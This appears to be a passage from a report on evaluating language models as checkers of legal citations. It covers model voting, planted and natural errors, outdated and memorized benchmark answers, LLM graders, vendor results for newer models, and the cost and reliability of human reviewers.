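Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, for example by majority vote. On 158 claims, however, at least four models were wrong, so a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone. It makes more sense to send a claim to a person whenever the models disagree.

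Natural errors are harder to collect than planted ones because court records contain mostly errors that are easy to catch. Liu and colleagues warn that their results, which come mostly from planted errors, may not carry over fully to real filings. A test set can include both kinds if evaluators report the results for each separately.

### Old questions, memorized answers and automated graders

An answer key can become wrong when the law changes, as the two-year answer did in 2004, so every item needs a date. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend storing each source as it stood on the item's date. After a change, the researcher keeps the old item as a test of past law and adds a new one for the current rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz also advise against comparing a system with access to a commercial citator to one with only public texts.

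Models may also have seen the answers in training. If a model scores almost as well without the documents as with them, the test is partly measuring its memory. Changing the facts of a question so that its answer changes also helps, because a memorized answer will then be wrong. Unpublished questions are the safest, and Vals AI keeps a private set for this reason.

Grading long answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it, as Chen and colleagues did for their 21 models. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) uses grading instructions meant to catch omissions. The grader reads a source, lists the claims needed to answer the question, and marks the answer "partial" if any are missing. But it can only list claims that are in that source, so if the source were *Goodman*, it could mark the two-year answer complete. If the grader also had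 a full list of the needed sources, it would be much more likely to notice that § 1658 was missing.

A model that grades answers can also make the same mistakes as the models it grades, such as accepting a source just because it is on the right topic. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want experts to confirm the grades on high-risk claims, including deadlines. Researchers can check the grader by grading a random sample of answers by hand and publishing how often their grades match the model's.

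### How far the results apply to newer models

The newest models tested in the two main studies of citation checking were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but their recent test results cover answering legal questions or doing legal work, not checking citations.

OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index, on September 17, 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* reports that in OpenAI's own run on 200 private questions from Legal Research Bench, Astra for Law passed the overall correctness check on 54%, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports 53.8% for a later version based on GPT-6.2 Astra, up from "about 46%" less than two months earlier. The 54% and the "about 46%" are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI used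 different questions or settings, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

OpenAI also gives results from a test of 120 legal assignments run by the company Artificial Analysis. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 serious unsupported claims per assignment, or about four in the whole test, compared with an average of 0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Astra earned full credit on only 20.8% of the assignments and fell short on the other 95. At least 90 of those must have failed because the work didn't meet some requirement, not because it contained a serious unsupported claim. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people checking newer models' work should spend more time looking for gaps and less looking for invented claims.

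The percentages in the older studies are therefore a poor guide to the newest models. These may well be better checkers, although newer models did not always do better in Verma's tests. The base-rate arithmetic applies to any model, and all seven models that Demir and Canbaz tested had difficulty with missing support.

A firm can test a new model by planting errors in the firm's own documents and counting how many the model catches. If it catches 60 of 100, the measured recall of 60% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to reject a poor model but not to choose between two similar ones.

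### Reviewers' time and trust

If a person needs five minutes per citation, checking all 1,000 by hand takes 83 hours. Checking only the 154 that GPT-5.4 flagged takes about 13 hours but leaves 20 errors in the firm's documents. Checking only the 57 that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged takes less than five hours but leaves 32 errors.

Both researchers and practicing lawyers can lack the time for careful checking. Afane and colleagues considered Westlaw AI's 596 apparent false positives too many to review in full. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a test set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, based on a small pilot in a narrow field. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not carefully checking AI-generated citations.

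Human checkers also make mistakes. In a 2025 study by Vals AI, lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI scored 69% on 200 legal research questions, while four AI products scored 74% to 78%, according to Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*. The scores combined accuracy, citations and clarity of writing, so they don't show who would be better at finding someone else's errors, but they suggest that a firm should test its human reviewers as well as its software.

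Reviewers may also trust AI output too readily. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-earning law firms in the United States, had to write to a New York bankruptcy judge about a motion that contained 42 AI-generated fabrications, according to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*. Demir notes that the documented cases now include judges' orders. These incidents show that experienced people can miss obvious errors, but not how often they do or whether they would have caught more without AI. Finding out would take an experiment in which some reviewers see an AI checker's verdicts and others review the same documents without them.

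A reviewer can also be too skeptical. After dismissing four false alarms in a row, she may dismiss the fifth flag without opening the decision. If she wrongly dismisses one correct flag in ten, the firm catches 27 of the 50 errors instead of 30, so the recall of the whole process is 54%.

A firm can measure how reliably its reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into their ordinary work, keeping a list of them, and removing them before any document leaves the office. If reviewers find 16 of 20, their recall on that kind of error is around 80%, though with so few errors the true figure could easily be 60% or 90%.
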